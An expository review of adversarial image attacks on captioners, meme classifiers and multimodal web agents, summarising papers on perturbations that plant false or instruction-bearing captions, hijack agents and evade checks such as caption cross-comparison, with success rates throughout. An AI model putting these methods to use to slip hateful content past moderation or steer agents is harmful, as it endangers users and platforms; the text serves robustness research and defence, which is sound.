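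A model's written output may also not reveal that lettering influenced it. In *Nearly Solved?* (2024), researchers added white text that looked like a file path to pictures of faces, at 7% opacity, then asked GPT-4o whether the pictures were deepfakes. The attack succeeded in 6.64% of cases. In some of these, GPT-4o justified its verdict by citing a lack of evidence of manipulation and didn't mention the text.

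## Can an adversarial perturbation survive being turned into words?

Pixel noise seems unlikely to survive captioning. If a perturbation changes no words in the caption, the text classifier receives the same input as it would without the attack. *Language Guided Adversarial Purification* (2023) bases a defence on this idea. BLIP, which CaptionFool later attacked, captions the altered picture, and the caption guides an image generator that cleans the picture before classification. In one example, a perturbation made a classifier mislabel a truck, but BLIP's caption still included "truck".

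However, that attack targeted the classifier, not BLIP. Attacks on the captioner do far more damage. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports that changes of up to 4/255 cut a caption-quality score from 121.3 to 12.9 when the model uses a standard CLIP encoder. A later defence, *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024), guides its generator with an outline of the picture's edges instead of a caption, because attackers can manipulate captions too.

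### Which captions can an attacker reach?

Every picture within the attacker's budget produces some caption. The set of all these captions is

R(x) = { g(x′) : ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε }

where g is the captioner and x the original picture. A caption-only pipeline with text classifier h is robust at x exactly when h(c, t) = y for every caption c in R(x), where t is the accompanying text and y the correct label. If every reachable caption gives the right label, no permitted change to the pixels can produce a wrong one, because h gets nothing else from the picture. If even one reachable caption gives a wrong label, some permitted picture produces that caption, and an attacker can post it.

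Suppose the attacker of the skunk meme can reach four captions:

| Reachable caption | Label |
|---|---|
| a skunk standing in the grass | harmful |
| a skunk in a field | harmful |
| a black and white animal with a bushy tail | harmful |
| a cat sitting in the grass | harmless |

A budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of the picture's 150,528 pixel values, so the number of permitted pictures has more than 185,000 digits. An end-to-end model has to label all of them correctly. The text classifier has to handle only four sentences, which is the best case for captioning as a filter. But the pipeline is still not robust at this picture, even if only one of the permitted pictures produces the caption about a cat.

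The condition assumes that the text t is fixed and that the captioner always gives the same caption for the same picture. If the pipeline reads t from the pixels, the attacker can change both the caption and t, and the label has to stay the same for every pair the attacker can produce. If the captioner samples its words, R(x) has to include every caption it might write.

Nobody can list R(x) for a real captioner, so a proof of robustness at x would have to rule out all bad captions at once. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (2020) derives guarantees for whole pipelines in which one component recognises things in the input and another reasons about them. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses the rule that a stage with discrete outputs keeps the same output until its input has moved by a certain distance. Applying this rule to a captioner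 would require knowing that distance for every word in the caption.

### From changed captions to changed labels

In this invented example, two attacks start with the same 1,000 correctly classified images. The first is designed to disrupt the captions in any way, and the second to produce captions that change the label.

| | Disrupting captions | Seeking a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Captions that change | 600 | 400 |
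| Captions that change in meaning | 240 | 360 |
| Labels that flip after a change in meaning | 90 | 290 |
| Labels that flip after a mere rewording | 10 | 10 |
| **All flipped labels** | **100** | **300** |

Under the first attack, 400 captions stay the same, so their labels can't change. Another 360 are reworded but keep their meaning, such as "a skunk on the grass", and the text classifier misclassifies 10 of these. The remaining 240 change in meaning. In 150 of them the change doesn't affect the label, as with the pig that became a cow, and in the other 90 it does.

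The first attack changes 60% of captions but only 10% of labels, so the caption figure greatly overstates the damage. Reporting 10% as the pipeline's vulnerability would also be misleading, because the second attack changes fewer captions but flips 30% of labels. Robust accuracy on these images is therefore at most 70%.

Attacks on image tokenizers, networks that convert a picture into a sequence of codes from a fixed list, can change similar numbers of codes but do very different amounts of harm. *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers* (Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images. Both changed nearly all the codes. The first attack's objective did not reward pushing a code further once it had changed, and 98% of the answers survived. The second kept pushing,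 moved the tokenizer's internal features about twice as far, and left only 1% of the answers correct. In one case the model reported advanced diabetic eye disease in a healthy retina. The test used one model and a small set of images, but the difference is too large to dismiss. The number of changed words is probably a poor measure of harm for captions too.

### How one word can change the rest

If a captioner picks the word w because its score z(w) is the highest, a perturbation replaces w only when some rival v satisfies

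Δz(v) − Δz(w) > z(w) − z(v)

The left side is how much the perturbation raises the rival's score relative to the winner's, and the right side is the original gap. If "skunk" leads "cat" by 4.5, the captioner assigns it 90 times the probability, and many perturbations will not change the word. If the gap is 0.04, which corresponds to probabilities of about 46% and 44%, a slight shift in the scores is enough to change it. Once the captioner has written "a cat", it may well continue with "sitting on a blanket".

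Language models show this effect even without an attacker. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts in two number formats that round differently. Depending on the model and task, 49% to 100% of the outputs differed. With one small model, 59 of 100 outputs on maths problems diverged. At the point of divergence, the median gap between the scores of the top two candidate tokens (words or pieces of words) was about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 at matching points in outputs that agreed. The diverging texts differed in length by 34 tokens on average, and by as many as 236.

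More precise arithmetic makes such accidents rare. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that higher precision cut the share of diverging outputs from over 90% to 2.2% for one model. The extra precision wouldn't stop an attacker, who can change the scores by much more than a rounding error. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) describes single tokens in GPT-3.5's output, sometimes just a space, that greatly affected the text that followed.

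How much a change in the text matters depends on how the text is used. When Du and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model write programs, only 26% of the outputs were identical in both formats, but 98% gave the same test result. On maths problems, 19% of the same model's final answers switched between right and wrong. A caption-only classifier could likewise tolerate many rewordings but fail when a single word that determines the label, such as "skunk", changes.

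Captions can also change completely. In an example from *Induced Numerical Instability* (2026), a multimodal model described a small bathroom correctly, but after changes of up to 16/255 to the image, it described a dog in a room covered in distorted McDonald's logos. Such examples don't establish how often this happens.

Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, provide some evidence of how often simple image edits change a model's answer. They made 27 edits to each picture, including shifts of a few pixels, cropping, rotation and added text, and asked models short questions about the edited pictures. An edit changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer 7% of the time on average, but 36% of pictures had at least one edit that changed it.

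If the edits acted independently and all pictures were equally sensitive, the second figure would be about 86%. The instability is therefore concentrated in a minority of pictures, presumably those where the model was already close to another answer. These edits are not limited by a pixel budget, and nobody optimised them to fool the model. But an attacker needs only one edit that works, so the 36% is a better guide to the risk than the 7%, and a deliberate search might find many more such edits.

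### Does rounding remove the noise?

A captioner in effect rounds a picture to one of many possible sentences. Researchers have tested a simpler form of rounding, reducing the number of brightness levels in the picture, as a defence. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) tried this on handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*.

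| Pictures | Levels per colour | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 256 | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Digits | 2 | 98.8% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 95.0% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 92.7% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 38.3% | 18.1% |

*Ordinary classifiers, not retrained on the rounded pictures. Digits have a single brightness channel.*

Rounding works on digits because nearly all their pixels are close to black or white. On a scale from 0 to 1, a value of 0.05 still rounds to 0 after an attacker adds 0.3, the largest change allowed in this test. Photographs contain many intermediate values, and a pixel just below a rounding threshold crosses it after a tiny change. Using fewer levels spaces the thresholds further apart but discards details the classifier needs. Retraining on two-level photographs raised clean accuracy to 80.4% and accuracy under attack to 46.4%, with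 the attacker limited to changes of only 2/255. Very coarse rounding therefore gave some robustness but lowered clean accuracy by about 15 points.

Captions involve a similar trade-off. A captioner that wrote "an animal outdoors" for skunks, cats and rabbits would be harder to push into a different caption, but the text classifier could no longer recognise the insult. More specific captions preserve the insult, but they divide images into more categories, which gives an attacker more chances to change the caption.

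Captioning also favours the attacker in a way that pixel rounding does not. Pixel rounding acts directly on the small change, while a captioner chooses words only after its vision encoder has processed the picture, and the encoder may turn a small change in the pixels into a large change in its features. Image tokenizers also round after encoding. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked UniTok, a tokenizer that assigns each piece of the encoded picture to its nearest code, average accuracy on three sets of photographs fell from 84.1% to 0.0% at 2/255. They could also make a language model write a harmful caption of their choice, without access to that model, by changing an image so that its codes matched those of a suitable picture.

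### Does losing information help?

A caption can't contain more information about the label than the picture it describes. This is a case of the data processing inequality:

I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; X)

Here Y is the label, C the caption and X the picture. The mutual information I(Y; X) is the amount, in bits, by which seeing the picture reduces uncertainty about the label. If harmful and harmless memes are equally common, that uncertainty is initially 1 bit. A caption that indicates the right label 90% of the time for each label provides about 0.53 bits, and the picture must provide at least as much. The inequality still holds if the classifier also receives the accompanying text with either the caption or the picture.

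The inequality doesn't determine which information captioning discards. A captioner may omit the skunk, which people can still see, and keep the effect of the perturbation. Mutual information is also an average over pictures, whereas robustness depends on the worst permitted version of each one.

Compression alone does not make a classifier robust to adversarial perturbations. An end-to-end classifier compresses its input far more than a captioner does, since its output, "harmful" or "harmless", carries at most 1 bit of information, but PGD can still change that output.

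Losing too much information can even make robustness impossible. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, studied classifiers that work only from a representation of the input, which could be a caption. They proved that if all K labels are equally common, an attacker can cause errors on at least this share of inputs:

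1 − (J + log 2) / log K

J is the mutual information between the picture and its representation under the worst permitted shift of the inputs. With ten labels and J equal to 1 bit, the minimum error rate is about 40%, whichever text classifier processes the caption. With only two labels, the formula never exceeds zero, so it sets no useful minimum for a classifier that labels inputs as harmful or harmless. A large J does not guarantee robustness in either case.

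Some researchers have trained networks with an information bottleneck, which rewards a network for keeping information about the label in its internal representation and penalises it for keeping information about the picture. Furutanpey, Frangoudis and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Bottleneck Injected Deep Neural Networks for Task-Oriented Communication*, argue that deeper networks have more opportunities to filter out noise this way. On CIFAR-10, a usually powerful attack by Carlini and Wagner cut an ordinary network's accuracy by 87 points, but cut the accuracy of a network with a deep bottleneck by only 7. Yet the simpler, one-step fast gradient sign method cut the bottlenecked network's accuracy by 40 points. The two attacks limit changes to the picture differently, so they aren't strictly comparable, but when a crude attack does more damage than a refined one, the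 refined attack's search for a damaging change has probably stalled.

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models* (Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues, 2021) had already reported this problem in similar models. On handwritten digits, restarting PGD from more random points reduced a bottleneck model's accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, the strongest combination of attacks reduced accuracy to 0% for ordinary networks and 15.8% for the best bottleneck model, with large differences between training runs. The bottleneck may have helped a little, but much less than earlier tests suggested. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) still describes adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, as the strongest baseline defence.

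In a toy task from Korshunova and colleagues, one input always reveals the label and usually takes a large change to reverse. A second input agrees with the label 90% of the time and takes only a small change to reverse. A perfectly compressed model would use only the first input, but the trained bottleneck model used both, and small changes to the second fooled it.

A narrow bottleneck can even create a weakness. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied networks that represent more classes than they have internal dimensions, so that the classes overlap. Suppose a network has two dimensions for four classes. It represents skunks and cats as opposite directions along one axis, and roses and dogs along the other. A picture with 0.6 units of evidence for a skunk and 0.5 for roses gets the label "skunk".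 If an attacker adds 0.2 units of evidence for a cat, the skunk score falls to 0.4 and the label changes to "roses", although the evidence for a skunk is still the strongest.

In an artificial task of this kind, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts when each class had its own dimension. Robust accuracy fell when there were fewer dimensions per class. In image classifiers, the overlap between classes predicted how a successful perturbation changed the scores of unrelated classes, and the predictions were better when the bottleneck was tighter. They don't claim that overlap is the only cause of adversarial examples, and the results may not carry over to captions, which aren't short lists of continuous numbers. But a captioner has to represent many thousands of words internally with far fewer dimensions, so its word scores could be vulnerable in the same way.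 Concept bottlenecks, which classify through a list of named properties, don't uniformly improve robustness, according to *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026).

### When the model also sees the image

The condition on R(x) is not enough for a caption-augmented model, because the altered pixels also reach the final stage directly. Such a model is robust at x only if

f(x′, t, g(x′)) = y for every permitted x′

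An attacker who cannot change the caption may still flip the label through the image features. But the attacker cannot choose the caption and the features independently, because both come from the same altered picture.

Suppose the model adds a score for the image to a score for the caption and labels a meme harmful if the total is positive. For the skunk meme, the scores are 2 and 1.5. An attack on the image features alone lowers the first score to −1, which would fool an image-only model, but the caption keeps the total at 0.5. Changing only the caption so that its score falls to −1.5 also leaves a total of 0.5. The model therefore withstands either attack alone, but an attack that lowers the image score to 0 and also changes the caption brings the total to −1.5, and the model no longer labels the meme harmful.

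For another meme, the caption could be the weak point. If the image score is 1 and no permitted change can push it below 0.5, a model that uses only the image is safe. But if the model also adds a caption score that the attacker can lower to −1, the total can become negative.

Loughzali and colleagues offer some evidence that an attack on one route to a classification need not damage another. They classified medical images either directly from a tokenizer's codes or from pictures reconstructed from those codes. An attack through the reconstructed pictures reduced that classifier's AUROC to at most 0.013 for all four tokenizers, while the classifiers that used the codes still scored 0.74 to 0.78. For the tokenizer MedITok, an attack on its internal features cut the code-based classifier's AUROC from 0.919 to 0.239 but left the picture-based classifier's at 0.923. Neither attack was designed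 to break both routes, so one that was might succeed. It would probably be easier against a caption-augmented model whose captioner shares its vision encoder.

### Why the gradient vanishes at the caption

Suppose a captioner scores "skunk" at 2.00 and "cat" at 1.90, and brightening one pixel raises the score for "cat" to 1.91. "Skunk" still has the higher score, so the label stays the same. The space of possible pictures divides into regions with one caption each, and the borders between regions take up almost none of it. The gradient of the label's loss is therefore zero almost everywhere.

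The chain rule gives the same result. If c stands for the numbers that encode the chosen word and z for the word scores, then

∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂c · ∂c/∂z · ∂z/∂x

A small change in the word scores doesn't change the chosen word, so the middle factor is zero. This makes the whole product zero, even if the text classifier's loss responds strongly to the word and the word scores respond strongly to the pixels.

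The bad captions are still in R(x), and an attacker can use the captioner's word probabilities to search for them, as Show-and-Fool did. Rounding pixels also destroys the gradient, but Chen, Wu and colleagues reduced accuracy on 16-level CIFAR-10 photographs to 6.7% by computing the gradient through a smooth approximation of the rounding step.

The attacker does lose guidance about which caption would flip the label. That hardly matters for a hateful meme, but finding a suitable caption might take many attempts when there are thousands of fine-grained product categories.

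## What happened when a captioner was added to the same system?

The closest published comparison of the two designs comes from research on web agents, programs that use a multimodal model to shop, search or post on websites for a user. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents*, Wu, Koh and colleagues (2024) attacked three versions of the same agent, one with captions from an external captioner, one with captions it wrote itself, and one with no captions. The agent was easier to hijack with either kind of caption than without captions. But the three versions also differed in what the attacker knew and in how well the model could see the picture, which could explain much of the result.

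### One agent, three versions

At each step, the agent receives the user's request, a screenshot with numbered elements and a text list of those elements. It then writes its reasoning and an action, such as clicking on element 30. Small pictures on a webpage can be hard to make out in a screenshot, so developers often have a small public model caption each one and add the captions to the list. Wu and colleagues used LLaVA for this, which makes the agent a caption-augmented model. In the self-captioning version, the main model writes the captions, and a third version has no captions. The main model saw the screenshot in every version, so none was caption-only.

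The test consisted of 200 tasks on imitation classifieds, shopping and forum websites. In each task the attacker controlled one picture, such as the photo in a seller's listing, and could change its pixels by up to 16/256, a common limit for changes meant to be imperceptible. The attacker tried either to give the agent a false belief, for example about a product's colour or price, or to make it do something unrelated to the request, such as leaving a comment. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's goal.

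The attacker had white-box access to the captioner in the version with LLaVA and could push it towards a chosen sentence. The other two versions depend on a closed model, so Wu and colleagues used a transfer attack computed on four CLIP encoders.

With white-box access, the attacker could make LLaVA write captions with content that no picture shows. One caption called a jet ski listed at $3,500 the cheapest item on the page and gave its price as only $500. Other captions contained instructions, such as to upvote a post and not mention the message.

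### The results

A revised version of the paper, *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. It gives these results for GPT-4o:

| Version of the agent | Attack | Captions carrying the attacker's text | Attacker's goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA writes the captions | White-box, on LLaVA | 92% | 31% |
| GPT-4o writes the captions | Transfer | 38% | 19% |
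| No captions | Transfer | – | 10% |

The 2024 version covers four models. Its figures are higher because they include only attempts to create a false belief. GPT-4o was much better at resisting attempts to redirect it, which succeeded only 11% of the time with LLaVA's captions.

| Model | LLaVA's captions | Its own captions | No captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 75% (82%) | 43% (77%) | 21% (60%) |
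| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% (62%) | 32% (64%) | 12% (44%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 58% (61%) | 26% (62%) | 18% (46%) |
| GPT-4o | 48% (74%) | 34% (74%) | 18% (73%) |

*Attack success rate, with the same agent's success on the user's own requests without an attack in brackets*

The order is the same for all four models. For the first three, captions also made the agent much better at ordinary tasks, so some attacks without captions may have failed because the agent was too weak to carry out the attacker's goal. That doesn't explain the results for GPT-4o, which did ordinary tasks about equally well in all three versions but was almost twice as easy to attack when it wrote its own captions.

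The tasks favour captions because Wu and colleagues used only requests that their best agent, which had a captioner, could complete. That agent could complete only 17% of the full benchmark, so the figures in brackets probably overstate how much captions help on ordinary tasks.

### From a bad caption to a bad action

The revised paper treats the agent as a graph whose nodes are the agent's components. An edge runs from one component to another that uses its output. The weight of an edge measures how much of the attacker's information passes through it. In the version with LLaVA, the edge from the captioner to GPT-4o has a weight of 0.92, because 92% of captions carried the attacker's text. The weight at the end of the graph is 0.31, the share of tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

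Dividing the two gives an estimate of how often a bad caption led to the attacker's goal:

0.31 / 0.92 ≈ 34%

This figure is an upper bound because it assumes that every successful attack involved a bad caption. If the attack instead succeeded on all of the 8% of tasks with unaffected captions, bad captions would account for only 23 of the 31 points, a success rate of 25% on the tasks that had them. GPT-4o therefore failed to act on between two thirds and three quarters of the bad captions, so controlling the caption was much easier than controlling the agent.

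For the self-captioning version, the same division gives 0.19 / 0.38 = 50%, but this is harder to interpret because the altered picture also reaches GPT-4o through the screenshot. With the screenshot and no captions, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks. If it also succeeded on 10% of the tasks where the caption was unaffected, those would account for about 6 of the 19 percentage points. A bad caption would then have led to the attacker's goal about 34% of the time, the same as with LLaVA. This correction is rough because the pictures that mislead GPT-4o in a screenshot are probably often the same ones that it captions wrongly.

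Wu and colleagues also let the attacker insert text directly instead of altering a picture, and this attack succeeded on 40% of tasks. An attacker who could change only the pixels of one picture succeeded about three quarters as often.

Other components can also make a system easier to attack. The revised paper tested agents with an evaluator, which criticises the agent's attempts, and with a value function, which scores possible next steps. Compromising them raised attack success by 15% and 20% respectively, in relative terms.

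### Did the captions cause the difference?

The 31% and 10% figures don't isolate the effect of captions, because the attacker could inspect LLaVA but not GPT-4o. The attack worked on LLaVA, a public model, rather than on captioning in general. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the pictures altered to fool LLaVA, it described 95% of them accurately and never produced the attacker's caption. When the main models wrote their own captions, the attack succeeded with the same pictures on only 5% or 6% of tasks.

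Access to the model alone can make an even larger difference. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that an agent would click on the attacker's item. Their white-box attack succeeded 91.9% of the time on average. The altered pictures worked 81% to 94% of the time on models closely related to the one they were made for, but only 4.5% to 24% on models from other families. Differences in access could therefore produce a gap like the one between 31% and 10% without any captions.

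The gap may still matter to a company choosing a design. If its main model is secret and its captioner is public, adding the captioner gives attackers a component they can study on their own machines. But this weakness comes from using a public captioner, and the company could avoid it by keeping the captioner private or having the main model write the captions.

The 19% and 10% figures are a fairer comparison because both come from the same kind of attack on the same model. With 200 tasks, the nine-point gap is also unlikely to be due to chance. However, the self-captioning agent sees each picture on its own, while the agent without captions sees the altered picture only within a screenshot, where it takes up less than 5% of the area and nearby text may show what the picture really is.

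Wu and colleagues tested each factor separately. They placed an altered picture and three ordinary ones on a blank page and asked the model to pick the first one that matched the attacker's description.

| Width of picture / width of screenshot | No text about the original picture | With such text |
|---|---|---|
| 128 / 2048 pixels | 29% | 13% |
| 256 / 2048 pixels | 40% | 33% |
| 128 / 512 pixels | 45% | 22% |
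| 256 / 512 pixels | 55% | 38% |

*Share of trials in which the attack succeeded*

The attack succeeded more than four times as often in the best case for the attacker as in the worst, although the model wrote no captions in either case. Han and colleagues found that size had a similar effect on their white-box attack, even though they computed a new perturbation for each size. The attack succeeded 62.8% of the time when the picture filled 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. The close-up view alone could therefore explain why self-captioning nearly doubled the success rate. Giving the agent the same close-up without asking for a caption could separate the effect of the close-up from that of the caption.

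An end-to-end meme classifier normally receives the meme by itself and at full size, so it would lack the protection that the web agent got from seeing a small picture on a crowded page. The 10% figure is therefore probably too low an estimate of how often such a classifier would fail.

The agent also outputs an action rather than a label. Only a few of the actions available on a webpage serve the attacker, and the agent may have to pursue the attacker's goal over several steps. A hateful meme passes as soon as its label changes, and a caption that leaves out the skunk might be enough to change it, but in Wu and colleagues' test a vague caption would usually count as a failed attack. However, some of their attacks used captions containing instructions, which a small classifier like PromptHate's was never trained to follow. The percentages for agents therefore can't be converted into percentages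 for classifiers.

### When the caption and the picture disagree

GPT-4V could usually recognise the pictures that had fooled LLaVA, but it still followed the false captions in most tasks. Wu and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on text when it contradicts the image. However, GPT-4V gave its accurate descriptions when it was given the picture alone, so it may not have made out the picture in the screenshot well enough to detect the contradiction. In either case, giving the final model the image as well as the caption was not an effective check on false captions.

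Accurate captions did not prevent the attack from succeeding. Han and colleagues tested two versions of an agent that used CogVLM, an older open model, with captions from BLIP-2. They aimed their attack at CogVLM's final action, not at BLIP-2, so the captions probably remained mostly accurate. The agent still clicked on the attacker's item 96.2% of the time in one version and 95.8% in the other.

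They also ran Wu and colleagues' attack on the same agents, altering pictures so that BLIP-2's caption would contain an instruction to choose the attacker's item. The agents made the intended click in only 8.9% and 9.3% of tasks. For an attacker who can inspect every component, attacking the action directly was about ten times as effective as manipulating the caption.

The low rates don't necessarily mean that BLIP-2 resisted the attack. When Han and colleagues inserted similar orders directly into the page's text, the agents obeyed only 9.6% and 4.8% of the time, so CogVLM evidently ignored most such orders, whatever their source. In both studies, the success rates for altering the caption and inserting text directly were fairly close. The studies differed mainly in how readily the agent followed text.

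Han and colleagues' attack also worked better with a shorter target. It succeeded 70.4% of the time on average when they targeted a full response with reasoning, and 91.9% when they targeted only the few words that determined the click. The shorter target also took less than a third as many rounds of optimisation. An end-to-end classifier's label is also very short, so a white-box attacker might find it easier to change the label than to make a captioner write a whole sentence. However, changing a single word of the caption may be enough to make a caption-only pipeline fail.

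### Comparing the caption with a fresh one

Wu and colleagues tried several ways to stop the attack on the captioner, including defensive prompts and paraphrasing, which still left the attack with a success rate of 27.5%. Paraphrasing can disrupt an instruction that depends on exact wording, but if a caption calls a black phone white, the paraphrase will probably call it white too.

In a much more effective defence, the main model writes its own caption for the picture, and the system compares it with the captioner's. If the two disagree, the system treats the captioner's version as suspect. This cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero, which makes sense because the pictures altered to fool LLaVA hardly ever fooled the main model.

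However, that result is for an attacker who targets only the captioner. An attacker who knows about the check would try to make both models write the same false caption. The transfer attack got GPT-4o to write the attacker's caption for 38% of pictures, so Wu and colleagues give 38% as the upper bound for an attack on the check. The agent would not act on every false caption. If a third to a half of them led to the attacker's goal, as in the calculation above, the attack would succeed on 13% to 19% of tasks.

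The 38% upper bound applies only to that transfer attack, and a better attack would raise it. In *Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2025) computed perturbations on 19 CLIP-type encoders instead of four and tried to swap one object for another, such as a cat for a dog or an apple for an orange. With a budget of only 8/255, they changed GPT-4o's description in 65.8% of cases and GPT-4.1's in 62.5%. These swaps may be easier than some of Wu and colleagues' targets, which included prices and sellers' names, and the attack had to fool only one model. Still, the check is probably weaker against current attacks than the 38% suggests.

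The check also can't stop an attack that doesn't use the captions. Han and colleagues' attack on the final action succeeded 90.5% of the time with the check and 91.9% without it. The agents' success on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 92.5% with the check, so it interfered with some harmless pictures.

The check is expensive for web agents because each picture needs another call to a large model, and 70% of the pages in Wu and colleagues' test had more than ten pictures. A meme usually needs only one extra call. But a company that can afford to run a large multimodal model on every meme could also have that model choose the label, so the check makes most sense when the company has another reason to keep the captioner.

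### Do newer agents behave the same way?

The newest model in Wu and colleagues' comparison is the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with and without a captioner on a leading 2026 agent. Han and colleagues ran their tests recently, but they used older open models so that they could inspect them.

The closest test to a replication on newer models is Jiang and colleagues' rerun of Wu and colleagues' transfer attack without captions. Each page showed eight items that fitted the request, so an agent choosing among them at random would pick the altered one 12.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 picked it 18% of the time on a page of films and 19% on a shopping page, while Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral picked it 10% to 14% of the time. With 100 trials for each figure, these results are close to chance.

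Jiang and colleagues' own image attack did somewhat better, raising the share of altered items chosen by GPT-4.1 from 11.8% to 18.8%. The same type of attack changed GPT-4.1's description of a single picture in most cases. Choosing among products and describing objects are different tasks, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But the large gap fits the idea that a model is much easier to fool when it processes a picture in isolation, as a self-captioning model does.

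Other recent tests used different attacks and did not compare agents with and without a captioner. *AgentTypo* (2025) reports that visible text in images worked significantly better than Wu and colleagues' image attack on the same set of tasks. The attack chose the text's position, size and colour by checking how well substitute captioners could read it, so a captioner can help an attacker even if the target agent doesn't have one. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) found that attacks on web tasks succeeded 44% of the time against GPT-5 and 30.5% against Claude 4.5 Sonnet. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) found that newer agents started to follow a malicious pop-up in only 1 of 30 trials, although such pop-ups had worked up to 100% of the time on some websites with earlier Claude models. Newer agents resist some attacks better, but these results can't show whether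 captions still make them more vulnerable.

In one recent experiment, captions made an attack less effective. *VisualMontage* (2026) describes an attack that misleads agents with a sequence of authentic pictures, chosen and arranged to suggest something false. It succeeded 72.1% of the time with the pictures alone and 63.7% with captions added. The paper suggests that accurate captions tie each picture to what it shows, leaving less room for a misleading interpretation. The attacker altered no pixels and did not need to corrupt the captions. The opposite result in Wu and colleagues' experiment may therefore depend on the attacker's ability to make the captions false.

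## Does a model resist better if it writes something before it answers?

Writing before answering gives a multimodal model some protection against attacks that ignore the writing, but much less against attacks that account for it. In the web-agent tests, GPT-4o was easier to hijack when it wrote its own captions, but it also saw each picture close up in that version, so the captions may not explain the difference. Experiments on classification and question answering avoid this problem because the model sees the same picture whether or not it writes. The writing ranges from a single word to thousands of words of reasoning.

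### One word, matched to a list of labels

Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, compared three multimodal models with the vision encoders inside them. To classify a COCO photograph, they asked each model to name the main object in a word or phrase. They put the answer into the sentence "a photo of ..." and used a text encoder to find the class name with the most similar features. The last step receives only the model's answer, so this is a caption-only pipeline with a very short caption. When tested on its own, each vision encoder matched the photograph's features directly to the same class names.

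| System | No attack | PGD at 8/255 | PGD at 51/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 89.2% | 31.0% | 6.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP | 87.5% | 48.3% | 22.6% |
| EVA-CLIP alone | 94.1% | 19.1% | 0.2% |
| BLIP-2, which uses EVA-CLIP | 86.5% | 28.6% | 3.0% |
| InstructBLIP, which uses EVA-CLIP | 89.9% | 21.1% | 3.7% |

*Classification accuracy*

All three models scored below their own encoders at first but above them by the end. At a perturbation of 8/255, LLaVA led its encoder by 17 points, BLIP-2 by nearly 10 and InstructBLIP by only 2.

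However, the attack targeted only the CLIP encoder. It was a white-box attack on CLIP's own label but closer to a transfer attack on LLaVA, which passes CLIP's features to a language model instead of matching them to class names. Some of LLaVA's advantage may therefore come from the attacker's choice of target.

Results from a second attack, designed by Carlini and Wagner, support this suspicion. The attack looks for the smallest change that fools its target, and Cui and colleagues did not require it to fool the target by any extra margin. It cut CLIP's accuracy to 44.9% but LLaVA's only to 80.6%, so perturbations that barely fooled CLIP usually did not fool LLaVA. InstructBLIP's accuracy under this attack was 37.8%, compared with 51.6% for its encoder, so writing a word first doesn't reliably help even when the attack doesn't account for that step.

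An attack on the whole system would raise the probability of a chosen wrong word, as Show-and-Fool did for captions. Cui and colleagues considered such attacks too computationally demanding for models of this size. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* reports that perturbations optimised through both the encoder and the language model still work mainly by disrupting the encoder's features. The encoder is therefore a sensible target, but an attacker who also has access to the language model can work out which changes to the features produce the wrong word. LLaVA's 17-point advantage would probably shrink by an unknown amount under such an attack.

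Longer answers did not clearly help. The models wrote a one-sentence caption for each picture, and a text encoder used it to search for the matching human caption. With LLaVA's captions, the search found the right match for 36.6% of unaltered pictures and 13.1% of attacked ones. CLIP, which searched with the picture itself, fell from 57.7% to 10.4%. BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP both fell below 2%, as did their image encoder. Cui and colleagues concluded that the language model added no notable robustness on this task.

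### Questions about the rest of the picture

The same models resisted the attack much better when they answered questions. On VQA v2, a large set of questions about photographs, the attack at 8/255 cut LLaVA's accuracy from 78.4% to 64.4%. CLIP's accuracy at naming the main object in these photographs fell from 89.2% to 31.0%.

The attack was designed to hide the main object, but many of the questions were about something else. LLaVA could still tell whether an altered photograph of a plane had been taken at sunset, but it got the plane's colour wrong. Accuracy fell most on questions such as "what animal" and "what color", and least on those starting with words like "is", "has" or "can". Many of these need only a yes or no, so a model that can't make out the picture will still get a good share of them right.

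Some questions hardly required the picture. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, LLaVA's accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 68.8% under attack, and Cui and colleagues note that the text is often enough to find the answer. Such results are weak evidence about memes like the skunk one.

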